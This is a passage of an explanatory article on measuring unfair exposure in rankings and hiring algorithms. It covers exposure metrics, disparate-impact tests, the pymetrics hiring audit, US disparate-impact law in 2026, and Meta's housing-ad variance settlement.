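The first term, disparity, is large when a few items get most of the exposure. The second, relevance, is large when exposure goes to the items that deserve it. The third is the same for every system. Reducing disparity tends to reduce relevance too. Shuffling the whole collection for every search would minimize disparity but fill the page with irrelevant results, while a fixed list with the best items on top would do well on relevance and badly on disparity.

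If two items are equally relevant and the two positions receive attention of 1 and 0.631, the ideal system puts each item first half the time. Each item's target exposure is therefore (1 + 0.631)/2 = 0.8155. A fixed order gives the first item 0.1845 too much exposure and the second 0.1845 too little, so the squared distance from the target is 2 × 0.1845² ≈ 0.068.

Now suppose the system randomizes the order but puts the first item on top 51% of the time. That item's exposure is 0.51 × 1 + 0.49 × 0.631 = 0.8192, and the other's is 0.8118. Each is 0.0037 away from the target, and the squared distance is about 0.000027.

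| | Fixed order | 51/49 order | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared distance | 0.068 | 0.000027 | 2,500-fold |
| Sum of absolute differences | 0.369 | 0.0074 | 50-fold |
| Second item's loss over a million requests | 184,500 looks | 3,690 looks | 50-fold |

The shift and the loss are both a fiftieth as large, but the squared score is 2,500 (50²) times smaller. Anyone who reads a score of 0.000027 as "practically fair" will overlook 3,690 lost views for every million requests.

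The distortion gets worse when an auditor averages the score over many kinds of request. Suppose one site uses a fixed order for one search in 2,500 and splits all the others evenly, while a second site uses the 51/49 order for every search. Both have the same average squared distance. If both sites always favour the same providers, the total loss is 50 times as large on the second site.

Small samples also introduce error. Diaz and colleagues estimate exposure from 50 sampled rankings per request, which they found was enough for their metrics to stabilize. But in the two-item case, 50 samples from a perfectly even system would give an average squared distance of about 0.0014 by chance alone, roughly 50 times the true figure for the 51/49 system.

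Squaring losses may suit anyone who thinks that shutting out a few people is much worse than slightly reducing exposure for many. In the earlier comparison, group B lost 100,000 appearances, either as two for each of 50,000 workers or as 100 for each of 1,000 workers whose listings never appeared. The sum of absolute losses is the same in both cases, but the sum of squares is 200,000 in the first and 10 million in the second. Because squaring gives the least weight to losses spread thinly across many people, an audit for diffuse harm should report the total loss alongside any squared score.

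### Groups of users and groups of providers

Exposure can also be unfair because of who sees what. A job board might give high-paid and low-paid vacancies their proper total exposure while showing the high-paid ones mostly to men. Wu and colleagues extend the squared distance to such cases with six metrics, which differ in how they group the users and the items. The most general is

$$\text{GG-F} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{G}_d|\,|\mathcal{G}_u|}\sum_{D}\sum_{U}\left(\bar{E}_{DU} - \bar{E}^*_{DU}\right)^2,$$

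where $\bar{E}_{DU}$ is the average exposure of the items in group $D$ to the users in group $U$, $\bar{E}^*_{DU}$ is the target, and $|\mathcal{G}_d|$ and $|\mathcal{G}_u|$ are the numbers of item groups and user groups. The other five are special cases in which every user or item forms a group of one, or all users form a single group.

Wu and colleagues illustrate the difference with a toy site that has four candidates and four jobs, all suitable for everyone. The site displays one job at a time, so the target for each job is a 25% chance. Suppose each candidate sees only two of the jobs, each half the time. Every chance is then off by 25 percentage points, and the metric for individual users and items is 0.25² = 0.0625, no matter which two jobs each candidate sees. If each candidate sees one high-paid and one low-paid job, the deviations cancel within each pay group and GG-F is zero. If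 the men see only the high-paid jobs and the women only the low-paid ones, GG-F is 0.0625.

The group metric averages the deviations within each group before squaring them. Random variation in individual listings therefore mostly cancels, while a tilt against the whole group remains, which is what an auditor of diffuse harm wants to measure. But opposite shifts within a group also cancel, so an auditor who draws the groups badly will miss them. Squaring still shrinks the average that remains, so Group B's shift of −0.001 becomes 0.000001.

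### Inequality between groups and within them

Li, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Unpacking Provider Exposure Unfairness*, borrow a measure of inequality from welfare economics, the generalized entropy index. If $x_j$ is provider $j$'s exposure divided by the average exposure of all $M$ providers, the index is

$$\text{GEI}(\alpha) = \frac{(x_1^{\alpha} + x_2^{\alpha} + \dots + x_M^{\alpha})/M - 1}{\alpha^2 - \alpha},$$

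with separate formulas for $\alpha = 0$ and $\alpha = 1$. The index is zero when all providers have equal exposure. A small $\alpha$ gives more weight to providers with very little exposure, and a large $\alpha$ gives more weight to those with a great deal. If equal exposure isn't the right target, an auditor can divide each provider's exposure by that provider's own target first.

The index splits exactly into two parts. The between-group part is the inequality that would remain if every provider had the average exposure of their group. The within-group part is a weighted sum of the inequality inside each group.

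The split helps distinguish a loss spread across group B on the job site from one concentrated among a few workers, even when the group's average is the same. Suppose group A also has 50,000 workers, each with an expected 100 appearances. If every worker in group B has an expected 98, then at $\alpha = 2$ the between-group part is 0.000051 and the within-group part is zero. If 1,000 workers in group B never appear and the other 49,000 still have an expected 100, the between-group part is unchanged, but the within-group part is 0.0050.

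In the second case, all 1,000 buried listings belong to group B, even though differences between the groups account for only 1% of the total. A small share therefore doesn't mean that group membership hardly matters. Li, Feng and colleagues say that the split is a statistical description and does not identify causes.

Chance variation can also be much larger than the between-group part. The figures above use expected appearances. In observed counts, each worker's total varies by about 10 by chance, which adds roughly 0.005 to the within-group part and lowers the between-group share to about 1%, even when the loss is spread evenly.

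For small shifts, the generalized entropy index has the same weakness as the squared distance for every $\alpha$. In the two-item example with $\alpha = 2$, it falls from 0.026 for the fixed order to 0.00001 for the 51/49 order. The Gini coefficient, another common measure of inequality, falls only from 0.113 to 0.0023, in proportion to the shift. *Post-hoc Provider Fairness Adaptation via Hierarchical Exposure Alignment* (2026), a paper on making recommendations fairer, reports the Gini coefficient, Shannon entropy and the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean). The Gini coefficient and the coefficient of variation shrink in proportion to a small shift, while Shannon entropy's distance from its maximum shrinks with the square of the shift.

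### The attention model

Comparing exposure with any of these metrics requires an assumption about how attention falls with position. In the two-item example, lowering the second position's assumed attention from 0.631 to 0.5 raises the fixed order's squared distance from 0.068 to 0.125, even though the ranking is unchanged.

Sapiezynski, Zeng and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying the Impact of User Attention on Fair Group Representation*, criticize the logarithmic formula that Singh and Joachims use. Under that formula, attention declines so slowly that the last eight results in a list of 100 would together get more than the first. The formula also can't be adjusted for different kinds of lists, although people presumably look further down a list of résumés than a list of web pages. Sapiezynski and colleagues prefer a geometric curve, in which attention falls by a constant factor at each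 step and the auditor can choose the factor. Diaz and colleagues also consider a model in which a user may stop after finding a good item, so a listing's exposure depends partly on the quality of the listings above it.

The assumption about how far down the list users look can reverse the direction of a measured bias. Sapiezynski and colleagues ran the same query on a dating service 672 times over a week and used software to estimate each person's race from their photo. White profiles made up 48% of the profiles shown but came first 54% of the time, while Black profiles did comparatively well in the other high positions. More of the lists are therefore unfair to Black users than to others if users look mainly at the very top, but more of them favour Black users if users look at 30% to 45% of the results on average.

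An auditor who can't observe users' attention can at least repeat the calculation with several plausible curves for it. If the finding changes sign from one curve to another, it is too weak to support an accusation.

### The target exposure

The results from the dating data also depend heavily on the target. Black profiles made up 13% of the 4,407 different people who appeared during the week, but 16% of the average list. Sapiezynski and colleagues found Black profiles clearly over-represented when the target was 13%. They then used the share the service actually displayed as the target, because it might have been deliberately compensating for the disadvantage Black users face in online dating. The mixed results described above come from that second comparison.

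Outside figures can supply a target in simple cases. Sapiezynski and colleagues cite about 9.5 female nurses for every male nurse in the United States, so a fair list of nurses might have a similar balance. No such figures exist for Android developers in Greenville, Alabama with three years' experience. Auditors can instead use the group's share of all the results the site returned for that search. But if the site has already screened out some qualified women, the target will be too low, and a ranking that matches it will look fair. Sapiezynski and colleagues therefore recommend checking the earlier stages for bias first.

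### Averaging before or after the comparison

Suppose an auditor computes the squared distance for each list and then averages the results. In the two-item example, every list has one item on top and a squared distance of 0.068, so the average is 0.068 whether the order is fixed, split 51/49 or perfectly even. To find the tilt, the auditor has to average each item's exposure over the lists first and then compare it with the target.

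Tests of single lists can miss a consistent tilt for a similar reason. Sapiezynski and colleagues examined 412 lists from a résumé search engine, each with at least 100 candidates. For each list, they tested whether any curve for how attention falls with rank would bring women's share of attention close enough to their share of the candidates. About 92% of the lists passed at a threshold of one standard error, and all of them passed at two. Yet women were under-represented more often than men at all nine attention settings, which is the pattern a small, widespread harm would produce. The nine results aren't independent, because they come from the same lists, and the researchers present the case as a demonstration, not an audit of the site.

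Averaging exposure before comparing it with a target can hide harm when the lists come from different searches. A plumber ranked too low in searches for plumbers could make up the missing exposure in searches for electricians, where it is worthless. Diaz and colleagues therefore measure exposure separately for each request, whereas Biega and colleagues pool different requests. An audit for diffuse harm can average only over repeated or closely similar requests, compare each average with its target, and then add up the differences, keeping their plus or minus signs.

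### Disagreement on the same data

The metrics involve so many design choices that they often rank the same systems differently. Raj and Ekstrand applied a range of them to entries from two years of an academic search competition and to four book recommenders tested on 5,000 users. They found no clear consensus, and metrics that agreed on one dataset often disagreed on another. They could not yet tell which design choices were responsible. They also found that ratios are fragile. The proportional-exposure ratio grows without limit as the comparison group's exposure approaches zero.

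Wu and colleagues used six metrics to score 15 film recommendation models, each at seven levels of randomness, for a total of 105 systems. The systems' ranking on the individual-level metric usually had little in common with their rankings on the other five. *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2026) examined the exposure measures for individual items that don't account for relevance and found limitations in every one, some of which make a score hard to interpret or impossible to compute.

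Even metrics from the same family can rank methods differently. Li, Feng and colleagues tested eight methods for making exposure fairer, using data on computer games, Amazon products and beer. On the beer data, with one of the two underlying recommenders, FairRec was the fairest by the metrics with $\alpha = 0$ and 0.5, while ElasticRank was the fairest by those with $\alpha = 1$ and 2. FairRec also scored better on the Gini coefficient, and ElasticRank scored better on Shannon entropy. In repeated runs on the games data, most such reversals recurred every time, but one recurred in only a fifth of the runs.

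Two details of their procedure especially affect small providers. To simplify the beer data, they merged 614 breweries with fewer than ten beers each into one artificial provider, which hides any inequality among those breweries. Because the formula for $\alpha = 0$ does not work when a provider gets no exposure, they also added a tiny constant to every provider's figure. On the games data, changing that constant from a trillionth to a millionth of the average exposure reversed which of two methods counted as fairer.

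## Disparate-impact tests and what they miss

Investigators applying US employment law compare groups much more simply than the exposure metrics do. They calculate the share of applicants selected from each group and compare these selection rates. This requires only counts, not an attention curve or relevance scores. Most audits of hiring software use the same method.

Disparate impact is the legal term for a practice that applies the same rule to everyone but harms one group more. Such claims have traditionally not required proof of intent to discriminate. The US Supreme Court accepted them in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). The company required a high-school diploma or a pass in a general intelligence test for certain jobs. Neither requirement had much to do with performing the jobs well, and both disproportionately excluded Black workers.

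### The impact ratio and the z-test

Let $s_g$ be the selection rate of group $g$, and let $h$ be the group with the highest rate. The impact ratio is

$$r_g = \frac{s_g}{s_h}.$$

Under the four-fifths rule, a ratio of selection rates below 0.8 is generally evidence of adverse impact, the usual name for disparate impact in a selection procedure. The rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978.

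When few people apply, luck alone can produce a low ratio, so investigators add a two-proportion z-test. If $n_g$ and $n_h$ are the numbers of applicants and $\hat{p}$ is the selection rate of the two groups combined, then

$$z = \frac{s_h - s_g}{\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n_h} + \dfrac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n_g}}}.$$

The denominator is the typical size of the gap that luck would produce if both groups had the same true rate. In that case, luck would produce a $z$ of at least 1.96 in either direction about 5% of the time. Suppose an employer passes 60 of 100 white applicants and 45 of 100 Black applicants. The ratio is 0.75 and $z$ is 2.1, so the gap is large and statistically significant. If the employer instead passes 12 of 20 white applicants and 9 of 20 Black applicants, the ratio is still 0.75 but $z$ is only 0.9.

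On the imaginary job site, the problem is reversed. Group B's 4.9% divided by group A's 5.0% gives an impact ratio of 0.98, far above 0.8. But with 100 million chances in each group,

$$z = \frac{0.001}{\sqrt{0.0495 \times 0.9505 \times \frac{2}{100{,}000{,}000}}} \approx 33.$$

This treats every chance as independent, although the chances belong to only 50,000 workers in each group, some with better listings than others. If workers' own chances typically differ from their group's average by two percentage points, a test that treats workers as independent gives a $z$ of about 8, which is still too large for luck to be a plausible explanation.

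Collecting more data increases $z$ but doesn't change the ratio. At the same rates, $z$ would be 0.33 with 10,000 chances per group and 3.3 with a million, while the ratio would be 0.98 in both cases.

### Whether a gap of 2% should count

A size threshold screens out small gaps that are statistically significant. A very large employer will find such a gap between almost any two groups, because no two groups are exactly alike in their training, experience or choice of jobs to apply for. If every such gap led to an investigation, regulators would have more cases than they could handle, and employers would be tempted to adjust their results by race or sex. A gap of 2% can also be smaller than the errors in the data, for instance in who reports their race.

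The four-fifths rule also fails to flag the job site. Group B's chance of a top slot could fall to 4.0% without violating the rule, and the group would then lose a million appearances a year, or 10,000 interviews at one interview per 100 appearances. The threshold is the same for a firm with 50 applicants as for a site that makes 100 million rankings, although the loss is proportional to the number of applicants or rankings.

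The ratio also depends on whether successes or failures are counted. In *Jones v. City of Boston* (2014), about 1.3% of Black police officers and 0.3% of white officers had failed a hair drug test over eight years. The ratio of the pass rates was 0.99, yet Black officers failed about four times as often. A federal appeals court held that a statistically significant gap was enough to show disparate impact and did not also have to be large. Under the Uniform Guidelines, gaps smaller than a fifth can also count if they are both statistically and practically significant.

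For a large platform, the total loss is a better measure of practical significance than the ratio. Group B's loss is 100,000 appearances a year, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 75,000 to 125,000 if workers vary as much as assumed above. But a small firm that rejected every applicant from one group might never reach a threshold based on total loss alone. A regulator could therefore investigate when either measure crosses its threshold.

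Testing each stage separately can miss a gap that builds up across stages. If retrieval, scoring and re-ranking each have an impact ratio of 0.92, every stage passes the four-fifths rule, but the ratio for the whole process is 0.92³, or about 0.78, which fails.

### One vendor and 1,746 positions

The largest public test of hiring software in actual use concerns pymetrics, a vendor that screens applicants with online games that measure traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees in a role from random profiles in its database. The model scores each applicant from 0 to 1 and recommends those above 0.5. A position attracts 2,404 applications on average, so an employer is unlikely to look at the people the model doesn't recommend.

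*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4,197,168 applications from 3,372,132 people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers from December 2018 to December 2022. The vendor, pymetrics, supplied the data but could not edit or veto the research. The researchers first pooled all the applications, as pymetrics staff had done in an earlier study, and found no group with a ratio below 0.8. They then tested each position separately and flagged it if the ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant.

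| Group | Pooled selection rate | Pooled impact ratio | Positions tested | Flagged | Flagged after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 | 883 | 8.5% | 5.3% |
| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 | 772 | 17.6% | 10.6% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.97 | 748 | 6.1% | 0.8% |
| White | 58.3% | 1.00 | 877 | 1.9% | 0.5% |

The pooled gap for Black applicants is statistically significant and passes only because it is below the size threshold. The paper's counts imply about 155,000 applications from Black applicants and at least 480,000 from white applicants, which gives a $z$ of around 40.

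The last column of the table allows for the number of tests. In 772 tests of perfectly fair positions at the 5% threshold, luck alone would make about 39 gaps significant. Bommasani and colleagues use the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among the findings. The auditor puts the $m$ p-values in order from smallest to largest and finds the largest $k$ for which

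$$p_{(k)} \leq \frac{k}{m} \times 0.05.$$

The $k$ smallest p-values then count as findings. For example, if five tests have p-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.028, 0.045 and 0.2, and their thresholds are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, the first three count. The fourth does not, although it would have been significant if it were the only test.

The correction reduces the number of positions flagged for Black applicants from 136 to 82. If 5% of those 82 are false alarms, about four positions were wrongly flagged. The correction doesn't show that the other 54 are fair, and Bommasani and colleagues note that the uncorrected figures may matter just as much in law, since regulators can choose which employers to investigate.

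Black applicants submitted 39,986 applications to the 82 positions, 26% of all their applications. If the models had recommended Black applicants for these positions at the same rate as the most selected group, 11,513 more of those applications would have gone forward, an average gap of 29 percentage points. Pooling had therefore hidden large gaps in particular jobs, a more conventional problem than a small disparity across all jobs. For Asian applicants, the corresponding figures are 115,317 applications and 29,320 lost recommendations, an average gap of 25 points.

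The gaps appeared even though pymetrics tries to remove bias from every model before using it and the games contain no overt demographic information. The results may not carry over to vendors that screen résumés. Only 40% of applicants reported their race. Bommasani and colleagues expect the missing data to make their totals too low, but if people who report their race score differently from those who don't, the ratios could be wrong in either direction. Only 16% of applicants reported living in the United States, and over half gave no country, so US law may not govern some of the decisions tested against the four-fifths rule.

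The study also has no measure of how well anyone would have done the job. Adverse impact can start an investigation without that measure, but it doesn't prove that an employer broke the law. The researchers can also use the same dataset to study how often one person is rejected everywhere, which is a separate question from the gaps between groups.

### How pooling hides a gap and splitting blurs it

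Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, an article by the same researchers, gives the example of a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs. Suppose each job attracts 1,000 Black and 1,000 white applicants, and the tool recommends half of the white applicants for each. If it recommends 70% of the Black applicants for the warehouse job and 30% for the finance job, both groups have a recommendation rate of 50% across the two jobs. The ratio of the Black rate to the white rate is then 1 overall, but 0.6 for the finance job.

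Pooling can even reverse a gap when the groups apply for different jobs. Suppose a vendor recommends 80% of white applicants and 60% of Black applicants for one job, and 20% and 15% for a more selective job. The ratio of the Black rate to the white rate is 0.75 for both jobs. If 80% of Black applicants apply for the first job and 80% of white applicants apply for the selective one, the pooled rates are 51% for Black applicants and 32% for white applicants. Pooling can also make a fair vendor look biased if one group applies mostly for jobs where nearly everyone is rejected.

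Splitting the data by position removes these distortions but leaves fewer applicants in each test. If a position has 30 applicants from each of two groups and the model recommends 18 from the first, the gap is significant only if it recommends 10 or fewer from the second, a ratio of 0.56. The test would not flag a ratio of 0.7. Comparing each group with the one that has the highest recommendation rate also exaggerates gaps in small samples, because when groups are treated equally, the highest rate is partly due to chance.

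An auditor can avoid much of this trade-off by measuring the gap inside each position and then adding up the results. With a fixed comparison group $h$, the total shortfall over positions $j$ is

$$T = \sum_j n_{gj}\,(s_{hj} - s_{gj}).$$

Suppose there are 100 positions, each with 300 applicants from each group and selection rates of 50% and 47%. The ratio of the rates is 0.94 and a typical position has a $z$ of 0.7, so a position-by-position audit would find almost nothing. Taken together, the positions give a $z$ of about 7 and a shortfall of 900 recommendations. Gaps in opposite directions would cancel in this total, so the auditor should also test whether the gaps vary between positions by more than chance would explain.

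### What a cut-off throws away

All these tests require a yes-or-no outcome, but models produce scores and rankings give an order. Bommasani and colleagues split the scores at 0.5, following pymetrics' own practice, though some clients received three or five tiers instead. This cutoff treats a score of 0.51 the same as 0.99 and the opposite of 0.49.

Under New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021, employers that use automated tools to screen candidates must have an independent auditor calculate impact ratios by sex and race, and must publish a summary. If a tool gives scores, the city's rules replace the selection rate with a scoring rate, the share of a group that scores above the median of everyone in the sample. The result therefore depends heavily on the choice of cutoff. The city had first proposed comparing average scores. The law doesn't require a significance test or set a minimum ratio.

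The median may be far from where an employer stops reading. Suppose two equally large groups have bell-shaped scores with the same spread, and one group's average is lower by a tenth of a standard deviation. With the cutoff at the median, the impact ratio is 0.92. If the employer interviews only the top 5%, the ratio falls to 0.81. For the top 1% it is 0.77, which fails the four-fifths rule. A published ratio of 0.92 could therefore accompany a much larger gap in interviews.

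A median cut can also exaggerate a small difference. In Singh and Joachims' example of six applicants, all the men score above the median and all the women below it, so the women's impact ratio is zero, even though the two groups' average scores differ by only 0.03.

Reducing ranks to "selected" or "not selected" loses information in the same way. A page might show five listings from one group in positions 1 to 5 and five from another in positions 6 to 10. If "selected" means appearing on the page, the impact ratio is 1, but under the logarithmic attention curve the second group gets only 54% as much exposure as the first.

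Khaziev, Casavant and colleagues (2019) faced this choice when they built a test for clothing searches in *Recommendation or Discrimination?*. The test checks whether searching with a photo of a model returns models of the same skin tone more often than expected from the catalogue. Their strict standard requires the right proportions at every rank, while a looser one pools the top results. They consider the looser standard usually sufficient for a shop that displays only a handful of items, which is reasonable if shoppers look at all of them. They also apply the 80% rule in both directions, so over-representation by more than a quarter counts as bias too.

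Local Law 144 has problems besides the cut-off. Vendors can supply records from several employers for one audit, and the city's worked example appears to merge them. The same kind of pooling hid the gaps at pymetrics. Bommasani and colleagues recommend measuring each position separately. They also cite research that found the law had limited effect because employers decide for themselves whether it covers them.

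### The US legal position in December 2026

Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main federal law on job discrimination, in 1991. The complaining party must first show that a particular practice causes a disparate impact. The employer must then show that the practice is "job related" and "consistent with business necessity". Even then, the complaining party can win by showing that the employer refused an equally effective alternative with less impact. These rules remain in force, but the federal government has largely stopped enforcing them.

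The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel gives the government's reasons in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion dated 9 June. It concludes that the guidelines of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, are unconstitutional. It argues that because nearly every job requirement affects some group more than another, liability for unequal results pushes employers to balance their hiring by race. One example is New Haven, which discarded a promotion exam for firefighters after white candidates did best. The Supreme Court ruled in 2009 that this discriminated against those candidates. The opinion also objects to the burden of proving that a test is valid, which under one of the guidelines' methods involves 34 "essential" items of documentation.

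The Office of Legal Counsel reads disparate impact as only a way to detect probable intentional discrimination. Under this reading, an employer need only show that a practice is a rational way to serve a valid business purpose. The plaintiff must prove that the specific practice, and not outside factors or the employer's other practices, caused the gap, and must identify an alternative that works equally well.

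*Griggs* poses a serious problem for this reading, because the trial court found no discriminatory intent and the Supreme Court still ruled against the company. According to the opinion, the facts in *Griggs* showed a serious risk of intentional discrimination. The opinion's standard for business necessity is also hard to square with the ordinary meaning of "necessity", and a company could meet it with almost any model trained on job-related data. In favor of this reading, the Supreme Court has warned that liability based on statistics alone could lead to quotas, and an employer can't easily correct a racial gap without considering race.

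The intent requirement would usually defeat a claim about a slight tilt in a ranking, because a trained model can produce a tilt that nobody chose or knew about. Causality is also hard to prove when several stages each add a little. Unlike human judgement, software can be rerun with one component changed, but outsiders rarely have the access to do this. The requirement to show an equally effective alternative may be even harder to meet. In Singh and Joachims' example, closing the gap in exposure lowered ranking quality by 0.4%. The opinion holds that an employer can reject an alternative whose cost or effectiveness is reasonably debatable, so even that small loss might defeat a claim.

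The EEOC has moved in the same direction. In a letter to the commission's chair for the Democrats on the House education and workforce committee, Scott protested that the EEOC had decided to stop enforcing the ban on disparate impact. In October 2026 the EEOC rescinded its guidance on the use of criminal records in hiring. According to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*, it has also sent the White House a proposal to withdraw the Uniform Guidelines for review. The withdrawal was still pending in early December. The federal personnel office, OPM, had already removed references to the guidelines from its hiring rules.

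Auditors would lose data as well as a threshold. The guidelines require employers to keep the applicant records used to calculate selection rates. DirectEmployers (2026), an employers' association, reports that the government renewed approval for this record-keeping in June 2026, through June 2029. Becker (2026) points out in *Does your employer discriminate?* that separate annual reports on the race and sex of companies' workforces helped investigators find the systemic discrimination behind some of the EEOC's largest settlements. Hsu (2026) reports in *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* that the commission has voted 2–1 to end those annual reports. According to the law firm Seyfarth, commissioner Kalpana Kotagal had defended collecting demographic data for disparate-impact work, and the chair cited the Justice Department's opinion in reply.

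The opinion and the change in priorities don't repeal Title VII. National Law Review's *Federal Enforcement of Disparate Impact Is Receding* (2026) explains that workers can still bring disparate-impact suits under the statute, that the opinion doesn't bind the courts, and that state agencies enforce their own laws, some of them stricter. For example, an Illinois law that took effect in January 2026 forbids employers from using AI in hiring in ways that have a discriminatory effect. The opinion also doesn't address age discrimination, which a separate federal statute covers.

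Statistics on unequal results remain useful in federal cases too, because a large gap that an employer can't explain may be evidence of intent. The National Law Review article therefore advises companies to have lawyers direct their internal analyses under legal privilege, so that opponents in a lawsuit can't easily obtain unfavourable results. Companies that follow this advice will have less reason to publish their audit findings.

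## Meta's housing-ad settlement as a legal limit on skewed delivery

Employment law compares decisions about people, such as who passes a screening test. In 2022 the US government and Meta settled a case about how far the audience that sees a housing ad differs from the audience that could have seen it. In January 2023 they agreed on numerical limits for that difference. Facebook and Instagram users who never saw an ad for a home stood to lose, and they had no way of knowing what they had missed.

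The case began with an administrative complaint in August 2018. The following March, the Department of Housing and Urban Development charged Meta with violating the Fair Housing Act, which bans discrimination in housing. The Justice Department filed a lawsuit and a settlement on the same day in June 2022, and a federal court in New York approved the settlement on June 27. Meta denied wrongdoing and paid $115,054, the largest civil penalty then available under the act, according to the Justice Department's web page on the case, *United States v. Meta Platforms*.

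### How an auction tilts an audience

An ad's audience can become skewed even if the advertiser targets everyone in a city. Each time a user is about to reach an ad slot, Meta runs an auction among the ads that target that user. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula for an ad's score:

$$\text{total value} = \text{advertiser's bid} \times \text{estimated action rate} + \text{ad quality score}.$$

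The estimated action rate is Meta's prediction of how likely a user is to do what the advertiser wants, such as click the ad. Advertisers usually set only a budget, and Meta chooses the bid for each user.

Suppose an apartment ad bids $1 per click, and Meta predicts that 2.1% of the women and 1.9% of the men in its audience would click. Leaving ad quality aside, the ad is worth 2.1 cents in an auction to reach a woman and 1.9 cents in one to reach a man. Against a competing ad worth 2 cents for everyone, it wins every auction for women and loses every auction for men. Real competing ads vary in value, so delivery is usually skewed rather than completely split. Competitors can also skew delivery by bidding more for one group.

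Meta (2023) acknowledges that people's interests and activity can affect which groups see an ad, even without demographic targeting. The government's complaint went further, alleging that Meta fed information related to users' sex and race into the algorithms that choose who sees an ad (U.S. Department of Justice, *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement*, press release, January 2023).

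### The variance formula

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2022) required Meta to stop using a tool that found new users similar to an advertiser's existing customers for housing ads. It also required a new system to bring an ad's actual audience closer to its eligible audience. The eligible audience is everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting and has seen at least one ad of any kind on Meta's platforms in the past 30 days. Users count in proportion to how many ads they saw. If $m_u$ is the number of ads that user $u$ saw, the eligible ratio of group $g$ for a given ad is

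$$E_g = \frac{\sum_{u \in \text{eligible audience},\, u \in g} m_u}{\sum_{u \in \text{eligible audience}} m_u}.$$

The delivery ratio $D_g$ is the share of the ad's own impressions that went to group $g$, where an impression is one showing of an ad to one user. The settlement's measure of skew is

$$\text{variance} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_g |E_g - D_g|.$$

Variance here means the smallest share of impressions that would have to move between groups for the delivery ratios to match the eligible ratios. It is unrelated to variance in statistics. For example, suppose the women in an ad's eligible audience saw 60,000 ads last month and the men saw 40,000. The eligible ratios are 0.6 and 0.4. If the ad then gets 10,000 impressions, 5,200 of them from women, the delivery ratios are 0.52 and 0.48. The variance is (0.08 + 0.08)/2 = 8%, so 800 impressions would have to move from men to women for the ratios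 to match.

Because the formula uses absolute differences, its result shrinks in proportion to the shift, while the squared metrics shrink faster. But a limit of 10% is fairly loose. If two groups have equal eligible ratios, it allows a split of 60 to 40, a ratio of 0.67, which would fail the four-fifths rule. It can even allow an ad to reach no one in a small group. If Black users have an eligible ratio of 10%, an ad that none of them sees can have a variance of exactly 10%.

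Meta's technical paper, *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues, 2023), defends the baseline by arguing that Meta's rules already restrict targeting for housing ads and that the ranking algorithm doesn't affect who is eligible. But the ranking does affect how many ads each eligible user saw in the past month, and therefore how much each user counts toward the baseline.

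### The coverage targets

The settlement set a deadline for agreeing on numerical limits but contained none. The later terms set targets for coverage, which is the share of housing ads whose variance is at or below a threshold in a four-month reporting period, so not every ad has to meet the threshold. The parties announced the targets in a joint letter to the court, the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc. f/k/a Facebook, Inc* (2023). The results for mid-2024 come from *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) by Guidehouse, the consulting firm that served as outside reviewer.

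| Ads with more than 1,000 impressions | Target, April 2023 | Target from December 2023 | Result, May–August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, variance at most 10% | 82.6% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, variance at most 5% | 73.2% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race, variance at most 10% | 72.2% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race, variance at most 5% | 54.3% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

A second set of slightly lower targets covers all ads with at least 300 impressions. For instance, 80.1% of those ads must be within 10% by estimated race. Meta met these targets too.

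### How the Variance Reduction System adjusts bids

In response to the settlement, Meta launched the Variance Reduction System (VRS) for US housing ads in January 2023. After an ad has run for a while, VRS measures the ad's variance and starts adjusting its bids. Each time the ad could enter an auction, VRS uses a model called the controller to determine whether to raise the bid for that user. If so, VRS multiplies the advertiser's bid by a number above one, which makes the ad more likely to win. Another version also lowers bids.

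As Timmaraju and colleagues describe it, the controller's inputs are an embedding that summarizes the user and the direction of each group's current gap. They don't include the user's sex or race. For gender, the direction indicates only whether women have had too many or too few of the impressions so far, so the input is the same for a gap of half a point as for a gap of ten.

Meta trains the controller by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns to raise a score. The score is the number of new impressions in groups that are behind minus the number in groups that are ahead. If women are behind and the next batch contains 300 impressions from women and 200 from men, the score is +100. Separate controllers handle gender and race, and a set of rules combines them.

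Austin (2023), a Meta vice president, presents VRS in *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* as part of the company's broader civil-rights work. Austin reports that Meta extended VRS to US employment and credit ads in October 2023, which the settlement didn't require. The Justice Department endorsed the system and concluded that it would substantially reduce variance.

### Estimated race and privacy noise

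Users report their sex in their profiles, but Meta has no record of their race, so it estimates race using Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines census figures for a person's surname and ZIP code. Suppose 60% of people with a certain surname are white and 40% are Black, and a Black American is three times as likely as a white American to live in a certain ZIP code. For someone with that surname and ZIP code, the probability of being Black is (0.4 × 3)/(0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 1), or 67%.

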